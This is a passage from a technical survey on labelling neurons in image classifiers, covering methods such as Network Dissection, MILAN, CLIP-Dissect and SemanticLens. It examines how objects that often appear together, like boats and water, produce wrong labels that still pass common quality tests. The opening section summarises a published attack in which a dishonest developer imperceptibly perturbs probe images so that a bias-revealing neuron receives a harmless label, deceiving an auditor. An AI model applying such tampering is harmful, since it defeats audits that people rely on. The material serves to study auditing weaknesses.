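A label can also change when the objects in the pictures stay the same. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) made changes to probe images that were too small to see. In the scenario they considered, an auditor checks a model for bias using probe images supplied by its developer. A dishonest developer could tamper with the images so that a neuron that would reveal bias gets a harmless label.

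The attack starts with a neuron's current label $c$ and a target label $t$. Let $\bar a_c(x)$ be the neuron's average activation over the pixels of image $x$ that show $c$, and $\bar a_t(x)$ the same average for $t$. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to the image that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \bar a_c(x+\delta) - \bar a_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

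If $c$ is "bus" and $t$ is "bed", this lowers the neuron's activation on buses and raises it on beds. The condition on the right limits the change in any pixel value to at most $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so $\epsilon = 3/255$ allows a change of up to three steps. The attacker finds $\delta$ by following the gradient of the neuron's activation, which requires access to the network.

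Srivastava and colleagues tried this on unit 191 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 (another image classifier) trained on Places365. Network Dissection had labelled the unit "bus". They altered 2,532 of the 63,296 Broden images (4%). With $\epsilon = 2/255$, the IoU for "bus" fell to 0.10, and with $\epsilon = 3/255$, the label changed to "bed", with an IoU of 0.17. For the captioning model MILAN, altering 800 of 36,500 images (about 2%) by the same amount changed the description from buses to beds. Even the largest changes reduced the network's accuracy on the probe images by less than 2%, so checking accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack.

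The attack worked on most other neurons, at least in the later layers. With $\epsilon = 4/255$ and changes to fewer than 10% of the images, Network Dissection gave a new label to 96% of the tested neurons in VGG16's last convolutional layer and 99% in the last block of a ResNet-50. Changing a neuron's label to a particular one was harder. This succeeded for 49% of neurons in VGG16 and 23% in the ResNet-50, rising to 57% and 32% with $\epsilon = 6/255$. Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than labels for colours and textures.

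Random noise requires no attacker and no access to the network. Srivastava and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every probe image and counted how many labels changed in the last convolutional layer of VGG16:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The paper's abstract reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 can change up to 28% of labels. That figure is for MILAN (28.7%), and Network Dissection's is much lower. MILAN writes free-text descriptions, which can differ in wording alone, so its figure also depends on what counts as a change. Srivastava and colleagues used a text-similarity score and chose the cut-off by reading 500 pairs of descriptions. But their examples of changed descriptions include "plants" becoming "green grass", so some of the changes they counted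 are probably more in wording than in meaning.

The noise results suggest that many labels win by a small margin, since slightly disturbing the activations can put another label ahead. Co-occurrence is one possible reason for this. But a neuron that doesn't match any label on the list well would also have several weak candidates close together, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these cases.

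The deliberate attack differs even more from the boat and water problem. It changes the activations $a$ in the score $s(a, c)$ and leaves the concept annotations $c$ alone. The neuron is more active on beds in the altered pictures, so "bed" fairly describes its behaviour there. A confounded label arises from genuine photographs and normal activations. Detecting tampered images would protect the auditor from a dishonest developer, but it would not help when the boats in genuine photographs are always on water.

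### Varying only how often two concepts appear together

An experiment that isolates co-occurrence would keep the network, the vocabulary and the source of the images the same, and vary only how many images contain both concepts. The number of images with each concept must also stay fixed, or the base rates will change as well. If $N$ is the number of images, $n_b$ the number with boats, $n_w$ the number with water and $q$ the number with both, the collection must contain

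$$q \text{ with both}, \quad n_b - q \text{ with a boat only}, \quad n_w - q \text{ with water only}, \quad N - n_b - n_w + q \text{ with neither}$$

A researcher could draw such collections from one large annotated pool and increase $q$ step by step. The table below shows calculated results for the invented water neuron from the earlier example, which was active on 94% of images with both a boat and water, a third of those with water but no boat, and none of the rest. Each collection has 1,000 images, of which 100 contain a boat and 120 contain water. In the first row, boats and water appear together only as often as expected by chance.

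| Both | Boat only | Water only | Neither | IoU for "boat" | IoU for "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88 | 108 | 792 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 840 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 870 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 96 | 4 | 24 | 876 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The label changes from "water" to "boat" once about 94 of the 100 boat images also show water, even though the neuron and the base rates stay the same. For this neuron, the score for the wrong label rises steadily long before the label changes, so the experiment should record the margin between the two scores as well as the label.

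The activation threshold should be a fixed number, because a rule such as "the top 0.5%" would set a different threshold for each mixture of images. The researcher should also draw several collections of images at each value of $q$, to see how many labels change by chance alone. Some of the neurons should have a known correct label, because otherwise the experiment could show that labels change but not which of them are wrong. The outputs of a segmentation network, which Bykov and colleagues used in their test, would work for this purpose.

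In real photographs, a boat without water is likely to be on a trailer or in a shed, so removing water from the collection adds trailers and sheds. Computer-generated scenes avoid most of this problem because the researcher decides what goes into each picture.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses a similar design, but to study concept vectors rather than neuron labels. Its images come from FunnyBirds, a set of generated pictures of 50 invented bird species whose beaks, tails and other parts can be chosen separately. The researchers gave 70% of the birds with a certain type of beak the same type of tail, and divided the other 30% equally among the remaining tail types. Pictures like these would also suit the experiment on neuron labels, with the 70% share varied from chance to 100%.

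Related work on concept vectors also gives reason to expect an effect. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) notes that a concept vector is named after its probe dataset but may also represent a related concept, a problem it calls entanglement. When this happens, anyone testing the network's sensitivity to the named concept unknowingly measures its sensitivity to the other as well.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the isolating experiment on neuron labels, or to have repeated the swap between ADE20k and Pascal on a newer network. There may be such a study under another term, since researchers haven't settled on a name for the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested Network Dissection on only one network, so it isn't known whether 56% is typical.

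*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) is the closest to a repetition. It applied a different labelling method to 64 neurons using images from SUN2012, a collection of scene photographs, then tested the labels on pictures from Google Images. A label was confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures found for it activated the neuron. With SUN2012, 32 labels were confirmed, compared with 19 in earlier work with ADE20K. But the earlier work used a ResNet50V2 and the new study used an InceptionV3, so the difference could come from the network, the images or both. The comparison also covers only the number of confirmed labels, not whether any individual neuron's label changed between collections.

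Newer tools could remove the differences in vocabulary. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces human annotations with masks from a segmentation model that accepts any concept the user names. Researchers could then apply the same list of words to ADE20k and Pascal, and "bus" would no longer score zero just because one set of annotators wrote "autobus". Base rates, image style and the segmentation model's mistakes would still differ between the collections, so swapping them this way would complement the experiment with a varying $q$ but couldn't replace it.

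## How captioning and image-text models pass the correlation on

Labelling methods that need no annotated concepts, such as MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, use a second network, trained on images and text, to describe the probe images. This helps with missing concepts, because almost any word or phrase can become a label. But if a companion object appears in nearly all of a neuron's top-activating images, the second network will detect that object too. Associations from the second network's own training data can also change a label for reasons unrelated to the neuron.

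### Captioning the top-activating images

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann et al., 2022) introduced the captioning method MILAN. It represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask marking the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. A captioning model then describes what those regions have in common. To train this model, the researchers showed people these regions for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks and collected three descriptions of each neuron.

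MILAN generates up to 50 candidate descriptions and picks the one with the highest score. For a description $d$ and a set of masked images $E$, the score is

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ regardless of the neuron. The second term penalises generic descriptions. Without it, a neuron that responds to text on screens might get only the label "text".

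But this penalty depends on how common a word is, not on whether it names a companion object. Suppose people use "cat" 100 times as often as "carton" (an invented figure). "Carton" then scores higher unless the images make "cat" more than $100^{0.2} \approx 2.5$ times as likely as "carton". That helps if the neuron responds to cartons, but the penalty favors "carton" just as much if the neuron responds to cats.

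The captioning model can also learn mistakes from its training data, because the people who wrote the descriptions saw only top-activating regions. Oikarinen and Weng discuss a neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 that probably responds to blue, but the human annotators had described it as responding to underwater scenes.

Masks partly protect MILAN from labeling a neuron after a co-occurring object. One neuron in a scene classifier is active on grass near animals but not on grass without animals, and MILAN labels it "grass around animals". The masks show that the activation falls on the grass. But, as with the planes and the sky, they can't show whether the activation depends on the animals, because MILAN isn't given pictures of grass without animals for comparison.

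Describe-and-Dissect, the method of *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, uses general-purpose models instead of a specially trained captioner:

1. Cut the most active regions out of the top-activating images and add these crops to the probe dataset.
2. Take the images and crops that activate the neuron most, caption each with the captioning model BLIP, and have the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo condense the captions into five candidate labels.
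3. Generate ten images for each candidate with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and run them through the network to choose a label.

The correlation enters in the second step. BLIP describes the picture with no information about the neuron except what the cropping provides. The language model, instructed to delete unnecessary details, then shortens each caption. If the caption mentions a cat in a box, the model could easily delete the box.

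Looking for what the captions share removes objects that vary from image to image. When the researchers left this step out, a neuron that responds to the colour orange got the label "pile of oranges", which fitted only one of its images. But a co-occurring object that appears in most of the images will also appear in most of the captions. One of the spiderweb neuron's top five images doesn't fit the label "spider", but this might not prevent the error, because the label would still fit the other four captions.

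The generated images in the third step could reveal the mistake, since pictures of cats shouldn't activate a carton neuron much. This works only if one of the five candidates is right. The candidate whose images activate the neuron most gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0. The method then multiplies these points by the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's generated images and the original top-activating images, which favours "cat" if the originals are full of cats. The candidate ranked second on activation outscores the first if its similarity is more than 4/3 of the first's. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, but its human raters gave almost the same average rating to labels chosen with and without the similarity factor.

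The paper shows four labeling failures for neurons in a ResNet-50. The one closest to confounding involves a neuron that seems to respond to animal ears, but its label leaves out the ears and wrongly includes "resting". Another neuron seems to respond to line patterns, which the method missed because the lines were part of natural objects. A third label described one element of the images instead of their less obvious common theme, and a neuron with no clear single concept was labeled "patterned items". Converting images to text probably contributes to several of these failures, because the language model can't recover anything the captions omit. The paper gives contrast and spatial arrangement as examples of what may be lost.

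### Averaging image vectors

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that labels neurons without captions. SemanticLens crops a neuron's top-activating images to the parts that contribute to the activation, converts each crop into a vector with CLIP or a similar model, and averages the vectors. It then chooses the candidate label whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the average, or gives the neuron no label if no candidate is similar enough.

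Dreyer and colleagues argue that averaging reduces "noisy background signals". This is true of backgrounds that differ between images, but a model from Bouanani and colleagues shows why it fails for a constant companion. They write the vector of the $k$-th top-activating image as

$$v_k = \alpha_k c + \beta_k f + \varepsilon_k$$

where $c$ is the direction of the neuron's concept, $f$ is the direction of its companion, and $\varepsilon_k$ is everything else in the image. The average over $K$ images is

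$$\bar v = \bar\alpha\, c + \bar\beta\, f + \bar\varepsilon$$

If the remaining content is unrelated from one image to the next, $\bar\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$. The other two terms don't shrink, because $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ are averages of quantities present in every image.

As an example with invented numbers, take a neuron that responds to cartons, with top-activating images that all show cats in cartons. Let $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.8$ in every image, and suppose that $c$ and $f$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the text vectors for "carton" and "cat" point along $c$ and $f$, then

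$$s(\text{carton}) = \bar v \cdot c = 0.6 \qquad s(\text{cat}) = \bar v \cdot f = 0.8$$

The method labels the neuron "cat", and it would do the same with 30 images or 30,000. Dreyer and colleagues found that the average stabilizes at about 30 images in their ImageNet experiments. This makes the label stable, but the average can still represent the wrong mixture.

Discordant images help because they change the averages. Suppose that a share $q$ of the top-activating images show a cat in a carton and the rest, each with the vector $c$, show only a carton. "Carton" then scores $0.6q + (1 - q)$ and "cat" scores $0.8q$, before both are divided by the length of the average. "Cat" wins whenever $q$ is above 5/6. With 30 images, five cartons without a cat would produce a tie, and a sixth would give the neuron the right label.

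The same label scores higher even if $c$ and $f$ aren't perpendicular. If $c \cdot f = \rho$, the difference between the two scores becomes $(\beta - \alpha)(1 - \rho)$, which is smaller when $\rho$ is positive. The higher-scoring label names the object that contributes more to the image vector, and that depends on the image-text model as well as the picture. If CLIP represents animals more strongly than packaging, "cat" can score higher even when the carton fills most of the frame.

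A richer vocabulary doesn't solve the problem either. If the text vector for "cat in a carton" lies halfway between $c$ and $f$, it scores $(0.6 + 0.8)/\sqrt{2} = 0.99$, higher than either single word. This label describes the images very well but still wrongly suggests that the cat matters.

The resort and palm neuron mentioned earlier is a real example. SemanticLens labelled it "resort area", while Bouanani and colleagues' method, which subtracts the companion's direction, labelled it "thatch palm".

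Dreyer and colleagues also trace which neurons contribute to one another. In a ResNet-50, they found that a neuron labelled "long fur" contributes to the output "ox" and relies on a "grass" neuron in the layer below. They conclude that the "long fur" neuron responds to long-furred animals on green grass. Tracing these connections provides information that the neuron's top-activating images don't, but the conclusion depends on the "grass" label, which came from the same averaging procedure and could also be confounded.

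### What the image-text model adds

CLIP-Dissect compares a neuron's activations with numbers from CLIP instead of human annotations. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors while mismatched images and captions don't. Oikarinen and Weng compute a vector $I_i$ for every probe image and a vector $T_j$ for every candidate word, and fill a table with the products

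$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

Each column of this table serves as a concept vector $c_t$, with graded values instead of ones and zeros. The method then selects the column that best matches the neuron's activation vector.

This comparison can cover the whole probe dataset, but the default score uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. The default was more accurate when Oikarinen and Weng used ImageNet's validation images to label the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct labels are the class names. It was right for 95.0% of the neurons, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity over all the images. They think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. But the default score leaves out images of cats without cartons, which would show that a cat alone doesn't activate a carton neuron.

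The default score has roughly the form

$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top 100}} \log p(t \mid x) \;-\; \log p(t)$$

where $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word $t$ when it has to choose one word from the list for image $x$. The second term measures how well the word fits the top-activating images of neurons across the layer.

If boats and water always appear together, their labels tie under human annotations but almost never under CLIP, which gives the two words different similarity scores. The difference is sometimes useful. If both the similarity to "water" and the neuron's activation rise with the amount of water in the picture, then "water" is the better label.

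But CLIP may also favour "boat" in every such picture, perhaps because people who caption photographs of boats rarely mention the water. Suppose a boat neuron and a water neuron in the same layer have the same top 100 images in the same order. The first term is then the same for both neurons, and the second is the same for every neuron in the layer. Both neurons therefore get the same label, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

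A result from Oikarinen and Weng shows how much CLIP can contribute to a label. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no dogs or birds, to label output neurons of the ImageNet classifier. CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons (39%), while guessing at random among the 118 breeds would get about one right. It named the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons (37%). It correctly labelled two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

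A neuron can get the label "heron" even if its top images show dolphins and no herons, because the score is relative. CLIP only has to rate those images as slightly more heron-like than the images of other neurons, and the small differences add up over 100 images. A method based on annotations couldn't give the neuron this label, since a concept that appears in none of the images has an IoU of 0.

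The result shows that knowledge from outside the probe dataset can correct a label. However, output neurons are an easy test, as they were with the segmentation network, and 72 of the breed neurons still got a wrong label. Accuracy also depended heavily on the probe images. When the candidate labels were the 1,000 class names, accuracy across all the output neurons was 95.0% with ImageNet's validation images, 70.5% with Broden and 46.2% with CIFAR-100.

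The same outside knowledge may make a label wrong. Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect, like the human annotators, gave the label "underwater" to the ResNet-152 neuron that probably detects blue. It labelled another first-layer neuron "zebra", although that neuron probably detects stripes. A first-layer neuron receives input from only a few pixels at each position, so it can't recognise a zebra. The label "stripes" was available, since CLIP-Dissect gave it to a neuron in a ResNet-50.

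These mistakes could come from the images, if the most strongly striped ones showed zebras, or from an association in CLIP between stripes and zebras. To separate these causes, researchers could replace only the image-text model and keep the network, images and word list fixed. Oikarinen and Weng note that CLIP-Dissect allows this. If the label changed, the image-text model must have influenced it. If the label stayed the same, that would be weaker evidence against such an influence, because two image-text models may have learned the same associations from similar captions.

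### Does cropping help?

CLIP-Dissect uses whole images, and Oikarinen and Weng say its main limitation is that it lacks information about location. Describe-and-Dissect and SemanticLens both crop the images. According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, captioning models tend to mention things irrelevant to the neuron, and cropping removes them. The paper's evidence is a few examples with and without crops, and it gives no count of how many labels improved or got worse.

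The same paper warns against using crops alone and criticises an earlier method, FALCON, for doing so and missing concepts that belong to the whole scene. In one of the paper's examples, the crops were so tight that the captions were wrong, although the whole images clearly showed dogs. Zaigrajew and colleagues group Describe-and-Dissect with localisation-based methods and say more generally that existing methods can give overly specific labels that miss broader concepts.

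Another example is less convincing. For a neuron in an early layer, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic", which the paper counts as an improvement. But Oikarinen and Weng, who also worked on this paper, had treated "underwater" as a mistake for a different neuron that probably responds to blue. Both judgements could be right, since the neurons differ. But an early-layer neuron receives input from only a small part of the image, so "blue" is the more plausible label unless pictures of blue objects out of the water fail to activate it.

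Describe-and-Dissect crops images to rectangles, which can separate objects that are side by side but often can't separate an object from another one inside it. A rectangle around a carton will usually include the cat sitting in it, and a rectangle around a web will include the spider. Cropping can also remove something the neuron needs, such as the sky around a plane.

Researchers learn the most from a crop by running it through the network again. If a crop shows part of a carton without the cat and still activates the neuron strongly, the cat isn't necessary. If the activation falls sharply, the missing part may have mattered, but the drop could also come from enlarging the crop, which changes the size of everything in it. Describe-and-Dissect already measures the activation of every crop, but uses these measurements only to choose which images to caption.

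## Why a wrong label can pass the usual quality tests

Researchers usually test a label before relying on it. We can judge these tests using the water neuron from the invented example with 1,000 images, because we know that it responds to water and that its label, "boat", is wrong. It was active on 49 of the images, and 45 of those showed a boat.

### Rating the top-activating images

In the most common test, people look at the images that activate a neuron most and say whether the label describes them. For the water neuron, they would see a boat in nearly every picture and approve "boat", which does describe the images.

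Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall, the share of active images that contain the concept:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{B(a) \cdot c}{|B(a)|}$$

"Boat" has a recall of 45/49 = 0.92. The formula uses only images that activate the neuron, so nobody has to pay to annotate the others, which is one of the main reasons the test is so common. But this also means the raters never see the boats that fail to activate the neuron.

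Recall doesn't fall when a label is too broad. For the pet neuron described earlier, "animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall. Precision, the share of the concept's images that activate the neuron, doesn't fall when a label is too narrow, so "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have perfect precision. "Boat" also has high precision (45/50 = 0.90), because nearly all the boats are on water.

Hernandez and colleagues evaluated MILAN by comparing its labels with descriptions people wrote for the same neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, because it assumes that every neuron has a single correct description. Co-occurrence adds another problem. People who see only top-activating images would probably also write "boats", so the wrong label would score highly for agreeing with them.

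### Generated images and random controls

Researchers can also test a label on new images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, do this without human raters:

1. Put the label into a prompt for a text-to-image model and generate a set of pictures.
2. Run these pictures through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and average each activation map into one number. The controls are typically validation images from the dataset that the network was trained on.
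3. Compare the activations on the $m$ generated pictures, $A_1$, with those on the $n$ control photographs, $A_0$.

The comparison uses AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD):

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b] \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\bar b$ and $\bar a$ are the average activations on the generated and control images, and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation on the controls. An AUC of 0.5 or a MAD of 0 means the neuron responds no more to the generated images than to the controls.

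Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, whose correct labels are known. For the 50 neurons they tested in a ResNet18, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and an average MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for randomly chosen labels. The other three networks gave similar results.

This is good evidence that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from an arbitrary one, but a confounded label is far from arbitrary. The water neuron was labelled "boat" because pictures of boats usually contain a lot of water, which is rarely true of pictures for a random label such as "teapot". The sanity check would have been harder, and more relevant to co-occurrence, if the wrong labels had named things that often appear with the correct class.

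Suppose that every generated boat floats on water and that 2% of the control photographs contain water (both figures are invented). Suppose also that the neuron responds equally to all images with water, with or without a boat, and less to everything else. A generated boat then activates the neuron more than 98% of the controls do, and it has an even chance against the other 2%:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99$$

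If only the controls change, to photographs of water without boats, the AUC falls to 0.5. If a share $w$ of the controls contains water, the AUC is $1 - w/2$, so a control set in which one-fifth of the images contain water would still give 0.90.

MAD can be just as misleading. If the neuron outputs 1 for images with water and 0 for the rest, the random controls have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The MAD for "boat" is then 0.98/0.14 = 7.0, higher than the average for correct labels in the ResNet18. If every control photograph contains water, the difference between the two means disappears.

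The label "water" would also get an AUC of 0.99 against random controls, so CoSy couldn't show which label is better. A researcher could test this with matched controls, which contain the suspected companion but not the labelled concept. If the neuron responded to boats, "boat" would keep a high AUC against photographs of water without boats. But a neuron that responds only to boats on water would also pass this test, so the researcher would still need pictures of boats out of the water.

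To choose matched controls, a researcher has to suspect a particular co-occurring object. Good candidates are the second- and third-ranked labels and objects that appear in most of the top-activating images. Ideally, the controls would be generated images too. Kopf and colleagues found that output neurons responded slightly more to generated images than to photographs of the same class, so using photographs as controls could push the AUC a little above 0.5 even if the boats had no effect.

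Kopf and colleagues also tested labels for hidden neurons. In the last hidden layer of the ResNet18, labels from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both had an average AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.61 for MILAN. They note that INVERT may have an advantage because it chooses labels by their AUC. Scores of 0.93 suggest that most of these labels are related to what the neurons respond to, but they don't show how many name an object that often appears alongside the one the neuron detects.

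### Photographs from the web

Concept Induction, which labels neurons using about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, has a similar test that uses real photographs. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) applied the test to the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50V2 trained to classify ADE20K scenes. They searched Google Images for each label and measured how many of the pictures activated the neuron. They then did the same with non-target images, which don't show the labelled concept.

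Most tests of labels leave out this second measurement. The results for five labels show why it matters:

| Label | Neuron | Target images that activate it | Non-target images that activate it | Non-target images above 40% of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% | 1.5% |
| pillow | 3 | 98.2% | 61.3% | 7.2% |
| night table | 3 | 90.4% | 56.7% | 7.7% |
| mountain | 43 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 23.1% |
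| central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 19.7% |

All five labels exceed 80% on their target images, the level the 2026 case study on Concept Induction required to confirm a label. But neuron 43 reaches that level for both "mountain" and "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road. It is active on most images, whatever they show, so its response to target images alone is very weak evidence for either label.

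Neuron 3 is closer to the boat and water problem. Pillows and night tables both belong in bedrooms, and the neuron responds to most pictures of either. It could be detecting pillows, night tables, both, or something else in the room, such as the bed. Photographs of night tables in a shop, with no bed or pillow in view, would help distinguish these possibilities.

A web search for "boat" would also return mostly boats on water, so the water neuron would easily pass the 80% test. Its non-target rate might be low too, because that rate averages over many unrelated pictures. Suppose the non-target images are split equally among 30 other labels, and the neuron is active on 95% of the pictures for "lake" and 5% of the pictures for each other label. Its average non-target rate is then only 8%, well below the crosswalk neuron's 28.2%. Calculating a separate rate for each label would reveal the response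 to lakes without any new images.

Dalal and colleagues call the non-target rate an error margin and treat it as the chance that a detection is wrong. This is a mistake, because that chance also depends on how common the concept is. If 2% of all images contained a crosswalk (an invented figure), the crosswalk neuron would be active on 88.8% of those images and on 28.2% of the rest. Only about 6% of the images that activate it would then show a crosswalk:

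$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.888}{0.02 \times 0.888 + 0.98 \times 0.282} \approx 0.06$$

Requiring a stronger activation would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more crosswalks.

The non-target rate also depends on which images are used. Dalal and colleagues repeated their measurements on 1,050 ADE20K images, after paying people to add missing annotations. The share of non-target images that activated the crosswalk neuron at all fell from 28.2% to 21.5%, but the share that activated it above 40% of its maximum rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. ADE20K may contain more streets without crosswalks, which would activate the neuron strongly if it responds to roads or road markings. Confirming this explanation would require more than these measurements, such as sorting the non-target images by content.

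Dalal and colleagues conclude that the error margins from Google Images generally hold on ADE20K or are too pessimistic. They ran their final statistical tests only on concepts that had already shown a significant difference between the two collections, which makes this conclusion look stronger than it is.

### Sanity checks for the scores themselves

With annotations for a whole dataset, researchers can use scores that consider both the images that activate a neuron and those that don't. Oikarinen and colleagues propose two checks for whether a score is reliable. Both start with a concept that describes the neuron well and make its concept vector worse.

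The missing labels check changes a random half of the concept's ones to zeros, as if the label had become too specific. The extra labels check changes random zeros to ones until the concept has twice as many ones, as if the label had become too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in each version of the test. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

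The table gives the share of real neurons whose score fell. The last two columns are calculated from the invented example, with the water neuron's activations set to 1 or 0.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | "Boat" | "Water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.904 | 0.898 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.909 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.831 | 0.817 |
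| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.909 | 0.899 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| AUC, predicting activation from the concept | 95% | 59% | 0.957 | 0.994 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | 0.896 | 0.817 |

The first five scores pass both checks. F1 combines precision and recall and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. CoSy's version of AUC, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC", measures how well the neuron's activation separates images with the concept from images without it. It fails the missing labels check, as does MAD. The other version of AUC measures how well the concept predicts whether the neuron is active, and it fails the extra labels check.

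All five passing scores are higher for "boat" than for "water", so choosing the best of them doesn't correct the label. Recall and the second version of AUC are higher for "water", but that doesn't make them reliable. Recall would also be perfect for "outdoors" if all 49 active pictures were taken outside.

These tests fail mainly because most concepts are rare. For example, a neuron may match a concept found in 1% of images. If half of the concept's labels are missing, the unlabelled images join the controls but make up only about 0.5% of them, so CoSy's version of AUC falls by just 0.0025. Photographs of water likewise had little effect in the CoSy example because they made up only 2% of the controls.

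In an appendix, Oikarinen and colleagues discuss tests that use generated images. These tests count every control photograph as not containing the concept, even if it does, so some labels are always missing. The missing labels hardly affect AUC and MAD, which makes these metrics convenient but is also why the researchers advise against relying on them alone. They suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on existing photographs, then combining the two into F1. This wouldn't help with the water neuron if every generated boat were on water. If the neuron responded to those boats as often as to the photographed boats on water, precision would be 45/48 = 0.94. With a recall of 0.92, "boat" would then get an F1 of 0.93.

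The missing labels and extra labels checks both change labels at random, so neither tests for correlated concepts. Replacing "water" with "boat" changes labels only on images that contain one but not the other. In the invented example, this replacement removes 12 of the 60 positive labels and adds 2, whereas the missing labels check removes about 30 and the extra labels check adds about 60. A score can therefore pass both checks and still barely change when "boat" replaces "water".

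Another appendix uses real relationships between concepts instead of random changes. It swaps each concept for its smallest broader category or its largest subcategory in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The five passing scores again fell for more than 90% of neurons. This supports using the checks to detect labels that are too broad, such as "animal" for a dog neuron, or too specific. But these swaps don't test whether the checks detect confusion between things that often appear together, such as boats and water, because WordNet doesn't record which things people photograph together.

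Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score, so these gaps don't contradict their main result. A check for co-occurrence could replace each correct concept with the one that most often accompanies it and count how often the score falls. Researchers would also have to report how many images contain only one of the two concepts, because the score can't change if there are none.

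They also compared scores on neurons with known concepts, mostly output neurons, by testing whether each score ranked correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and F1, 0.76 for CoSy's version of AUC and 0.67 for recall. Most incorrect pairs in such a test match a neuron with an unrelated concept, so these averages are weak evidence of how well a score separates a concept from an object that often appears with it.

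### Predicting activations across the whole dataset

If a label is good, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict which images activate the neuron strongly and which don't. Researchers call this simulation, and correlation measures how closely the predictions track the real activations. Bills and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2023, using another language model to make the predictions. For images, the prediction can simply be whether the concept is present.

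Simulation is stricter than rating top-activating images because, in principle, every image counts. But annotating every image is expensive, so some studies evaluate only a mixture of top-activating and random images. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation fails the extra labels check on that mixture, because oversampling active images without correcting for it makes the score behave more like recall.

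*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents an affordable way for people to judge labels across the whole dataset. Raters see 15 images at a time and select those that contain the concept. Having three people annotate every image would cost about $600 for one neuron and label, or $108,000 for the whole study. The researchers reduced the total to $720 by choosing the images carefully and combining the ratings in a way that allows for mistakes. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in more detail.

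The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. At that error rate, if 10 of 1,000 images contain a concept, a single rater would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The method therefore uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that an image contains the concept, given how rare the concept is and how many raters marked the image.

To choose images, the researchers draw image $i$ with a probability roughly proportional to

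$$q_i \propto |\bar a_i \, \bar c_i|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c_i$ the estimated presence of the concept, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate comes from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. Each rating then gets a weight that corrects for how likely the image was to be drawn. This approach needed about 30 times fewer ratings than drawing images at random.

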